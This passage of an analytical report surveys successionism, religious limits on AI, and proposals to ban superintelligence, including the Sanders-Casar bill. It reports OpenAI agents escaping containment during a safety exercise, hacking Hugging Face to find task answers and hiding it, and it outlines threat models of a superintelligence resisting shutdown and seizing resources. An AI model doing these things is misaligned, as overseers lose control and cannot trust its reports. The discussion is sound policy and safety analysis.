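Faggella thinks a machine needs two traits to deserve to inherit the future, and that beating us is not enough. It must be conscious, and it must be capable of what he calls autopoiesis (literally "self-making"), by which he means that it keeps developing and finds new kinds of experience and value. He discussed these traits, and the kinds of succession he would want to avoid, in *AI After Us*, an interview with Robert Wright recorded in January 2026.

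These conditions answer some of the objections. A machine that wiped people out and then spent eternity calculating digits of pi would fail both. An efficient but unconscious civilisation of factories and data centres would also fail both, though under the evolutionary argument it would qualify as an heir if it won. Faggella calls what he wants to expand "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. It covers more than pleasure, so a galaxy of contented machines that never did anything new would not satisfy Faggella.

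But the conditions are hard to test. Researchers have no accepted way to detect consciousness in a machine, and "new kinds of value" is so vague that an enthusiast could find them in almost anything. A random string of letters is new, and by some mathematical measures it is more complex than a novel. For now, humans would have to judge which new things are worth having.

Taken strictly, Faggella's demand for consciousness would forbid anyone from handing the future to AI until researchers can show that the AI is conscious, which they can't yet do. A person who fears AI could accept that rule for a long time without sharing any of Faggella's hopes.

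### Why the idea might appeal to builders

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has a hypothesis about why successionism spreads among people who work on AI. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets that judgment aside because ideas can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth.

Most people who make AI more powerful have heard the argument that it could escape control and kill everyone, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit expects people to welcome any story that relieves the discomfort of this conflict. He lists other pressures too, including sadness at the thought of becoming obsolete, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a long habit of associating technology with progress. Successionism relieves all of these pressures at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, engineers can see themselves as doing good by helping to create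 it.

Successionism draws on the long-standing ideas that humanity is cruel and is wrecking the planet, that history has a direction, and that moral progress means caring about a wider circle of beings. Kulveit thinks culture keeps recombining such ideas until a version catches on. He adds that chatbots may now help this process, because some of them persuade users to believe in a partnership between people and machines.

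Kulveit's hypothesis is plausible, but similar explanations are easy to invent for any belief. A critic could say that people fear AI because having a terrible secret is exciting. Someone sure that disaster is coming may even find the belief restful, since their own failures would then matter less. The hypothesis also can't explain where successionism came from, because Moravec was writing in 1987, when hardly anyone felt guilty about being close to superintelligence. Kulveit admits that builders more often comfort themselves in other ways, such as thinking that the risk is low or that the good guys should build superintelligence first.

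Kulveit's hypothesis predicts that the discomfort should be strongest among people who are close to building AGI, so successionism should be more common among them than among equally well-informed people who work on something else. Surveys that found no difference would seriously weaken the hypothesis. Successionism might still be true even if surveys did find a difference, because people who work on AI may have thought about it more.

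### Is utilitarianism the larger danger?

AI Frontiers argues that the accelerationists who talk openly about machine heirs are a distraction from the greater danger posed by total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of well-being and are influential at the AI companies. It says that utilitarian sympathy for AI successors seems more common in the field, according to one researcher's estimate, and that employees can promote it without scandal because it sounds kind.

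The essay cites a distinction that Bostrom's former research institute sometimes drew between "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, and "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If happy AIs outlived us and filled the cosmos, the hx-risk would have come true but the x-risk would not. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians it discusses would endorse human extinction, but its concern is what they would do if they had to choose.

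The most worrying example in AI Frontiers is a public vote to limit the power of AIs and keep people in charge of everything. A utilitarian at an AI company might think that this "locks in" a mediocre future and deprives trillions of possible minds of happiness, and so might be tempted to release an AI that could take control. AI Frontiers cites the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly. It also cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though it acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human dictator, not a democracy.

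Utilitarians can answer much of this. They count human well-being as much as anyone else's, and extinction is a mistake people could never correct. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, and doesn't know whether AIs have any, should be especially keen to keep alive the only beings known to enjoy things. If AIs really could settle billions of stars, leaving one to people would barely reduce the total. Few people in the effective altruism movement act on a single moral theory, either. William MacAskill, one of its founders, whom AI Frontiers mentions, co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when you don't know which theory is right.

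The imagined saboteur is harder to dismiss, because if the possible future is large enough, even a tiny chance of securing it outweighs the interests of everyone alive, and waiting won't help if voters will never change their minds. The best utilitarian reply is Mill's case for rules without exceptions, which would forbid the saboteur to override everyone else even for reasons that seemed good. But such a rule only stops people who follow it. AI Frontiers has identified a real temptation, but it offers no example of anyone giving in to it, and much of its evidence about the AI companies concerns marriages and shared houses.

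The remedies AI Frontiers proposes also have problems. It suggests that the government should eventually block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. This would penalise people for holding a moral theory, and many of them entered the field to prevent extinction. It also recommends Eigenism, which says that each individual should care more about those with whom they have closer connections. Most parents feel this way about their children, but AI Frontiers proposes it for AIs, and an AI's closest connections might be to copies of itself. An AI that cared about everyone impartially would at least give some weight to eight billion people.

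### What successionists might negotiate

Successionists care about consequences, although not always the ones that matter to other people. Sutton said extinction would be OK if people were really holding the universe back. Someone could in principle persuade him that they aren't, perhaps by showing that a future with both people and machines would be better than one with machines alone. The welfare argument depends even more on facts, and would fail if machines turned out to feel nothing.

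There is little evidence about whether any of these successionists would refuse payment to change their position. Nobody seems to have offered Faggella a fortune to endorse AI as a permanent tool, and he gives up little by talking about the distant future. The evidence of outrage is mixed. If Tegmark and Musk remember correctly, Page treated a preference for humans as a form of bigotry, which is close to how people react when someone proposes a taboo trade-off. Faggella, by contrast, let Carson state his view and joked about his courage.

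Successionists differ most clearly in whether they name a condition for changing their minds. Faggella does, since he holds that a machine without consciousness and autopoiesis is not a worthy successor, and he has said that he wants something people would "gladly prefer". If that means everyone, then Ruth, who voted against superintelligence on principle, can block the handover for as long as she lives, but if a few engineers are enough, the condition protects nobody else. Faggella also seems much more flexible about the timing than about the outcome. He might accept a long delay, but he would not accept a permanent ban, because he rejects a future in which AI remains a tool forever.

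Sutton's statement "We should not resist succession" has no such condition. It does not specify what the successor must be like, how long people should wait, or what it would have to do to them before they could justifiably resist. Sutton may hold a more qualified view, as his answer about extinction suggests. But someone who took the statement literally could not agree to a safety test, because a test that a machine might fail is a way of resisting it.

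## Religious teaching on what AI must never become or replace

Faggella would hand the future to a machine that was conscious and kept finding new kinds of value. Under Catholic teaching no machine could qualify, because a person's standing comes from God and doesn't depend on what the person can do. The fullest statement of this view is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments. Much of it is positive about technology. It describes science as a way for people to work with God, and lists uses of AI that the Church would welcome, such as improving farming and forecasting extreme weather. Pope Leo XIV developed the teaching in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) and in several speeches since.

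Other religions have issued shorter statements or none. The limits they set protect the unique standing of the human person, worship, the work of clergy, moral responsibility for killing, and care between people. Some limits are absolute, while others depend on how people use the technology.

### The standing of the human person

The Vatican's case against treating AI as a person begins with the claim that human worth comes from being created "in the image of God", which an unborn child or a dying person shares in full. If worth depended on ability instead, a patient in a coma would be worth less than a healthy adult, and a machine that outperformed everyone might be worth more than any human. AI is a product of human intelligence, so the Vatican calls it "a tool, not a person".

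Leo repeated the point in a speech to scientists on 30 October 2026, at a meeting that the Vatican's bioethics academy organised with the Future of Life Institute. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) prints the speech in Spanish. Quoting his encyclical, he said that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He also opposed giving them rights or legal personhood. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that doing so "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity".

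The warning about legal personhood is practical. Companies are already legal persons, though nobody thinks they have souls. A legislature could address much of Leo's concern by making the owner of every AI system pay for the harm it does. Such a law would not affect the claim that a machine is not a person.

The effect of evidence for machine consciousness is less clear. If researchers showed that an AI could suffer, Leo's description of these systems would be wrong in one respect. But Catholics accept that animals suffer and do not regard them as persons, and the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, condemns making animals suffer needlessly. The Church could therefore forbid cruelty to machines and still deny that they are persons. Under this doctrine, no discovery about a machine's abilities could count in favour of its being a person, and a critic might object to that.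 But the same rule protects the patient in the coma, and a Catholic would see it as the doctrine's main advantage.

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, take a similar position. In 2019 their ethics commission published a statement of principles on AI, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. It says that no one should assign technology human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency, and it also appeals to the belief that humans are made in God's image.

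Jewish scholars can draw on an unusually old precedent. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and stories, tells of a sage named Rava who created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. When the creature could not answer him, Rabbi Zeira returned it to dust. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a being could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the creature if it could have served that purpose. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, one of the religion's main American branches, approved a paper in which Rabbi Daniel Nevins asks whether a robot might perform a religious commandment, and whether it is conceivable to treat an artificial agent as a person or as a Jew. Catholic and Baptist writers generally consider the question of whether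 an AI could be a person already settled.

### Worship

The prohibition on worshipping AI is the least flexible of all. Putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry, which the Ten Commandments forbid, and the Vatican makes no exception for AI, however impressive it is. The Vatican considers AI more tempting than the idols in the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI speaks, or seems to. It also argues that people who worshipped an AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans designed it and produced the material it learned from.

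On this account, using a chatbot is not in itself idolatry, but it risks becoming so when someone turns to AI for the meaning they should seek in God, or treats it as a greater being that shares responsibility for their life. The Southern Baptist statement likewise denies that AI is worthy of hope, worship or love. Muslims can reach the same conclusion without a new ruling, because Islam already counts giving anything a share in God's divinity as the gravest sin.

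Not every religion forbids revering machines, though. During the festival of Ayudha Puja, many Hindus honour the tools they work with, which now include cars and computers. In 2019 a Buddhist temple in Kyoto installed Mindar, a robot in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of mercy, to preach to visitors. Neither practice treats a computer as the supreme being, but anyone proposing an international rule against religious reverence for machines would have to explain to these worshippers why it did not apply to them.

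Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped build Google's self-driving cars, founded a religious organisation called Way of the Future in 2015. He told the American tax authorities that its purpose included the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He expected people to build something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and wanted control of the planet to pass peacefully from people alone to people and machines together.

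Levandowski had practical reasons to revere AI. His group's website suggested that powerful machines might want to know who had been friendly to their cause. On that reasoning, worship is a sort of insurance, and it would be pointless if the machines never came to power or did not care who had praised them. Believers in most religions also hope for rewards, so this doesn't prove that he was insincere. But he closed the organisation at the end of 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights charity, and announced a revival three years later. A founder can lose interest in a church and still believe its teaching, but nothing in this history suggests that he would have made great sacrifices to defend it.

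### Sacraments and clergy

In Catholic teaching, it is impossible for a robot to say Mass, not just forbidden. Under canon law, only a living human being can be baptised, only a baptised man can become a priest, and only a priest can consecrate the bread and wine. A machine cannot be baptised, so it could not consecrate them even if it recited every word perfectly.

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains the faith to the public, released a chatbot called Father Justin that looked and talked like a priest. Users soon reported that it had offered to hear their confessions and forgive their sins. Within days the organisation removed its title and clerical collar and presented it as a layman named Justin, and it continued to answer questions about doctrine. The Catholics who objected were complaining about a program posing as a priest, so they did not need the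 chatbot to be switched off.

Leaders of other faiths have set similar limits. In 2024, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles that commit it to using AI to support, and never replace, the connection between God and his children. Egypt's religious authorities have argued that software can help a mufti, a scholar who gives opinions on Islamic law, but can't take over the job, because a mufti has to understand the person asking and answer to God for the advice.

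Such rules leave much to judgement. A priest may use AI to find a quotation for a sermon, but it is less clear whether he may let it write the sermon. A Latter-day Saint and a Catholic could reasonably disagree about that.

### Moral responsibility for killing

The Vatican repeats Pope Francis's 2024 demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It argues that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which could set off an arms race and weaken the principle that states should fight only as a last resort.

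If the weapons improve, only one of the two reasons may still apply. Suppose human gunners defending a city would kill twenty civilians by mistake, and an autonomous system in the same battle would kill five. That would answer an objection based on civilian deaths. Someone who believes that a person must weigh every decision to kill would still object, because fewer deaths do not mean that anyone exercised moral judgement.

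Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that a human did decide to kill. The commander who chose the place, time and kind of target made a moral decision, just as an artillery officer does without ever seeing where the shell lands. Opponents reply that the officer at least picked the target, while an autonomous weapon may select a person no human has considered. The two sides could agree on every fact of a strike and still disagree about whether a human had decided to kill.

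Leo's wording leaves some room for AI to assist with grave decisions. He told the scientists that "certain decisions must never be delegated", but explained, as Catholic Culture reported, that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". A judge who reads an algorithm's advice about bail and then thinks through the case meets that standard. A soldier who approves eighty targets an hour probably doesn't, although a general might disagree. Leo also called for progress towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to InfoVaticana, so he does not seem to think that oversight can make every system acceptable.

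The Southern Baptist statement is more permissive. It accepts AI in war under traditional just war principles, says AI may reduce the loss of life, and requires human oversight or review of lethal action. It is as strict as the Vatican on responsibility, and says people cannot hand responsibility over to a machine.

### Care between people

Religious leaders' writing about care is mostly advice. The Vatican holds that no AI can feel empathy, because empathy involves the whole person, including the body. It says that AI can do good when it helps people form real relationships and harm when it replaces those relationships, but it does not conclude that lonely people must avoid chatbots. It applies the same reasoning to schools, where AI can be valuable as long as a pupil already has a teacher who knows them.

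The Vatican treats deception more strictly. It says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong. A widower may talk to a program, but the company that made it must not let him believe he is talking to a real woman.

Leo also told a group of Catholic legislators in August 2026 that AI "must never be allowed to erode" the family, which he called "this primary cell of society", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The dangers he had in mind included content that distorts young people's desires and economic arrangements that leave families insecure. Governments can reduce both by degrees, so legislators who agree with his absolute statement could still vote differently on every bill.

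### Who can bind whom

Whether a statement settles anything for believers depends on who issued it.

| Tradition | Who has authority | What they have issued on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | The pope and bishops, over all Catholics | An encyclical, a doctrinal note and many speeches |
| Latter-day Saint | The Church's president and apostles, over all members | Principles for the Church's own use of AI |
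| Southern Baptist | Each congregation governs itself | The 2019 statement and a 2023 resolution, neither binding |
| Eastern Orthodox | Self-governing churches, which can act together through a council | Remarks by individual leaders, but no ruling for all the churches |
| Sunni Muslim | Scholars, whose opinions bind those who accept them | Opinions and conferences, but no ruling for all Sunnis |
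| Jewish | Rabbis and the bodies of each movement | The Conservative paper, which leaves the decision to each rabbi |
| Buddhist and Hindu | Many separate schools, temples and teachers | Nothing from a body that could speak for either religion |

Some leaders from these traditions have also signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's bioethics academy launched with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, joined at Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and accountability, concern how people should design and use AI, and a company can follow them without taking a view on whether a machine could have a soul.

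Even in the Catholic Church, documents carry different levels of authority. Alexander Filipović, a Catholic ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes *Antiqua et nova* (2025) as a doctrinal note that draws together earlier statements by the pope and Vatican departments (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova anthropology and social ethics for our technological future*). *AI and the Vatican* calls the note's purpose unusual for the department that guards doctrine, because it was not written to correct errors about the faith. An encyclical ranks higher, and Catholics owe it serious assent, but a pope can revise much of what an earlier pope taught about practical matters. No pope could lift the ban on idolatry, which is far older than either document.

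None of this is strong evidence of what ordinary believers think. Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in a 1968 encyclical, but surveys have long found that most American Catholics see nothing wrong with it. Believers may ignore a pope's teaching on AI companions just as easily. They can also be stricter than their leaders, or reach the same view without reading any doctrine, as many of the Americans who rejected AI clergy in Friis and Riley's survey probably did.

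### How the Church came to accept organ transplants

Catholic teaching on transplants shows that a firm limit can change. In 1930 Pope Pius XI taught that people may not mutilate their own bodies except for the good of the whole body. A surgeon could therefore remove a diseased kidney to save a patient. Removing a healthy kidney to help someone else seemed to break the rule, and some Catholic theologians condemned kidney transplants between living people when surgeons began performing them in the 1950s.

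Others argued that a donor was giving a gift. They reasoned that if a man may risk his life by jumping into a river to save a stranger, he may surely give up an organ he can live without. This view prevailed, and the Catechism now accepts donation by the living if the danger to the donor is in proportion to the good the donation does. It also praises donation after death. In 2000 Pope John Paul II told transplant surgeons that donating an organ was a genuine act of love.

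The Church kept some limits. Doctors still may not kill or disable a donor to save someone else, and John Paul II rejected any trade in organs, so a sister may give her brother a kidney but may not sell him one. The theologians who changed the Church's mind described the operation as charity, and a higher price for the kidney would have weakened their argument.

A similar change is easiest to imagine for the rules about how people use AI. Catholics might come to accept a machine that adjusts a dying patient's treatment overnight, if they saw it as carrying out a doctor's decision and not making its own. It is much harder to see how they could reinterpret worship of a machine, since no charitable description would stop it being idolatry. Time is also a problem, because the Church took decades to settle its view of transplants, while AI developers release new systems every few months.

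### What believers could accept in a settlement

The bans on worshipping machines and on counting them as persons come closest to sacred values. Better AI performance would not count against either ban, and the texts contain no mention of a discovery that would lift them. The limits on weapons are only partly like sacred values, because they also rest on the consequences of war. The advice about AI companions and AI in classrooms rests almost entirely on consequences, and the Vatican tells people to evaluate each application in its own context.

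Nobody seems to have tested whether religious leaders would refuse payment to drop these limits. There is also little sign of outrage at AI companies. Church leaders have been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade in talks called the Minerva Dialogues, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the American bishops' conference (USCCB). Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the Pope thanked him and accepted his invitation "to walk together". People don't usually respond this way to someone whose work they consider an abomination. But Olah had not asked the Pope to recognise Anthropic's models as persons, and such a request might have had a colder reception.

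Most of these texts are compatible with even extremely powerful AI, as long as it remains a tool. The Vatican discusses AGI and superintelligence in its 2025 note without forbidding anyone to build them. Leo told the scientists, according to InfoVaticana's text, that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. Owen voted no for a similar reason, and evidence that such systems can be controlled could answer this concern. In December 2026, Leo encouraged winners of the peace prize to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes an instrument*. Some religious leaders want much stricter limits, and a number of them have signed calls to prohibit superintelligence.

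Leo also rejects the premise, shared by many successionists and accelerationists, that AI's course is inevitable. The first of his five points to the scientists was that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", so people can refuse some applications altogether. If he is right, Sutton's main argument against resisting succession fails.

A settlement with successionists would be far harder to reach. Negotiators might offer the churches strict limits on autonomous weapons, generous funds for the poor and a guarantee that only humans would serve as clergy, and ask in return that the law recognise advanced AIs as persons with a claim to part of the future. A Catholic negotiator could accept some legal arrangement for AI systems, as the law has for companies, and protections against cruelty to them. But she could not agree that they were persons in the sense that a child is, and the offer of funds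 for the poor in exchange would seem like a bribe.

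## Calls to prohibit AGI and superintelligence

Several campaign groups and two members of Congress have asked governments to forbid superintelligence, though Pope Leo has not. Most of these advocates, whom critics often call absolutists, have written down what would have to happen before work could resume, although some of their conditions might take decades to meet.

### From a pause to a permanent ban

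PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, makes the least absolute demand. PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training any system stronger than GPT-4 until people know how to make such systems safe and can keep them under democratic control. It wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once, but it doesn't expect them to hold back for long if others don't, so it also wants a global pause. The pause would be temporary but severe, because every leading laboratory has trained something much stronger since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and would now have to stop.

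The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would prohibit developing only superintelligence, and only until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Developers could keep improving less capable AI. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the harms that worried the signers, including economic upheaval, lost civil liberties and extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, signed it. Marketing AI Institute noted that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

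In 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while governments built institutions that could control it. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft cites an earlier proposal to hold back "godlike AI" until "experts and policymakers are confident" that developers can build it safely.

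In March 2023 Yudkowsky declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, writing in TIME that six months would be better than nothing but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis is narrower than the title because it applies only to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) develops a draft treaty from the book's argument. The word "premature" implies that building a superintelligence might eventually no longer be a mistake.

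Stop AI, a group that practises non-violent civil resistance, asks for a permanent ban on AGI, which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. It wants to prevent extinction and mass job loss, among other harms, and says human thought "should always remain" at the forefront. It demands that governments shut down every AGI project, including OpenAI, and names no condition for starting them again.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

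On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the most far-reaching of these proposals to have reached Congress. They introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders had pointed to a recent incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

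The Act combines a pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover even systems the size of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

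The permanent ban applies to superintelligence, and the sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of it within a few weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is AGI, so that version would have banned AGI too. Stan reported that the bill's text instead describes a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. The text also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

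The Act would also ban systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six such traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying its own functions. It would be illegal to develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

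Under Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, a person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a ban in every other country through treaties and export controls.

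Critics have focused on the list of precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers. If that is true, those models already have two of the banned traits. Reason also objects that people could go to prison for recklessness, without intending to break the law. A researcher might therefore face charges if her model developed a banned trait and prosecutors decided she had ignored warning signs.

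The first of these objections is strong. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but a company could not easily tell from the list of traits which of its products it would be allowed to keep. A supporter could reply that today's models are dangerous enough to forbid, as some people think, but that goes further than Casar's description of the bill. A test with a stated threshold, such as how much the model speeds up a laboratory's research, would meet much of the objection.

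Some people who share the sponsors' fears also oppose the bill. Gary Marcus, who was alarmed by Musk's comments about bootloaders, accepts that the world may need a pause, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Marcus (2026) objected in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the ban was permanent and that the United States would impose it alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

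The bill has been stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Even if it passed, President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, could veto it. In November, Casar told an interviewer that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, would also be a priority and might attract some Republicans.

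### The argument that nobody can build it safely

Most supporters of these bans rely on an argument about safety. Yudkowsky reached an early version of it in 2002, when he reasoned about goals that programmers would choose. Developers now train AI systems on huge amounts of data instead, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* updates the argument to fit. With the case for a worldwide treaty added, it goes roughly like this:

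1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the system is aiming at.
2. Training can therefore produce any goal that happens to score well, and that goal may come apart from the intended one when the system has new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
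3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and to stop them from switching it off.
4. People would lose that contest, because the system would be far better than they are at planning, persuasion and engineering.
5. Developers cannot learn from this failure, because it would kill them. Tests on weaker systems do not settle how a system will act when it is strong enough to win.
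6. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before this could happen, so developers should stop well before they seem close.
7. A superintelligence built in one country would endanger every other, so all of them have to stop.

The first five steps are meant to show that building a superintelligence would be a disaster, and the last two that only an early, worldwide halt would prevent it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher emphasized the sixth step most. He warned that some rival plans, such as letting American companies race ahead of China, might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

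People who reject the argument usually reject step 2 or step 5. Those who reject step 2 say that models trained on human writing have learned a lot about what people want, and that a system can be useful and safe without perfect goals. Yudkowsky would reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. The OpenAI agents, for example, evidently understood their supervisors' instructions, since they admitted to one another that they were going against them.

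The disagreement over step 5 is harder to resolve because the only decisive test would be to build the system. AI improves gradually, so an optimist expects developers to correct each generation's faults and use trusted models to watch newer ones. A pessimist expects the most important fault to stay hidden until the system no longer needs to hide it. The possibility of an intelligence explosion strengthens the pessimist's case, because developers would have less time between generations.

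The argument does not prove that everyone would die, but a ban doesn't require certainty. Owen voted against superintelligence because he thought there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Act for a similar reason. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and that people should not play such games.

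### Objections to a worldwide ban

Even people who accept the danger may doubt that governments could enforce a ban. But training a leading model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Scher's treaty relies on limiting the size of training runs and checking that countries comply. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

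Limits on chips would also become less effective over time. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who expected better hardware to make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years. If better methods also halved the computing needed each year, a training run after ten years would need about a thousandth as many operations, on chips 16 times as fast. A job that takes 16,000 chips today would then take one, and inspectors cannot find every chip.

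Belrose instead concluded from the faster hardware that if governments lifted a pause all at once, developers could suddenly train much larger models, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to control. PauseAI answers that it would pause the relevant hardware improvements too, and would not let training resume until people knew how to do it safely. Scher's treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. These measures would help, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect theoretical research done at home than to count chips in a warehouse.

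A ban might also concentrate power. Someone has to inspect the data centres and punish offenders, and a government with that authority could use it against critics or secretly build the forbidden system. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies, and thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The threat of airstrikes would discourage cheating, but attacking a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, the kind of catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

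Supporters reply that doing nothing would concentrate power even more, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence might dominate everyone else. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, people would live under the inspectors' authority for a long time to avoid the threat.

The last main objection is that a ban would give up cures and other benefits. Many supporters of a ban deny that it would sacrifice much. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who called superintelligence immoral, told the 2025 campaign that people should "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases, and that superintelligence was "completely unnecessary", according to Hardin. Specialised tools could do a lot of good. But Baron and Spranca expected people with protected values to deny that they face a trade-off, and it would be convenient for opponents of superintelligence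 if ordinary AI could do everything useful. Those opponents should be willing to say what they would do if it couldn't.

These costs matter much more for a permanent ban than for a pause. A ten-year pause would delay a cure, but a permanent ban would rule out every discovery that only a superintelligence could make. The safety argument also can't support a permanent ban by itself, because its first step describes how developers build AI now. If they learned to choose a system's goals and check them, the argument would no longer apply. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to believe either that nobody will ever learn to do this or that superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe.

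### Objections to a safe superintelligence

Even if researchers proved that a superintelligence would do what its owners ask and never harm anyone, some people would still have reasons to refuse it. The most serious reason concerns self-rule. If the system made better decisions than any parliament, governments that ignored it would fall behind. Elected politicians might end up approving advice they couldn't understand, and people would have little left to decide by voting.

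A defender could answer that voters already depend on experts, such as central bankers and epidemiologists, without giving up democracy, but voters can dismiss those experts, and other experts can explain their mistakes. Nobody could check a superintelligence in that way unless it was good at explaining itself. PauseAI's demand for democratic control and the requirement for public support in the 2025 Statement both address this worry.

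Objections about work are easier to settle because they are partly about money. Sanders warns that many millions of people could lose their jobs to AI and, according to Gioino, has also proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. A truck driver who fears losing his wages might accept a larger payment of this kind, but one who is proud of being needed might not, because the money would replace only his income.

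The fear of losing meaning is harder to assess. People still enjoy chess even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but they play chess for its own sake. A scientist who has spent twenty years looking for a cure wants patients to recover, and would have little reason to carry on alone if a machine could find the cure within days. Stop AI's statement about human thought seems to express this fear, and even a perfect safety record would not address that part of the group's case.

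### Which refusals are absolute

The conditions that these groups attach are the easiest of the four tests to apply.

| Position | What it would stop | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
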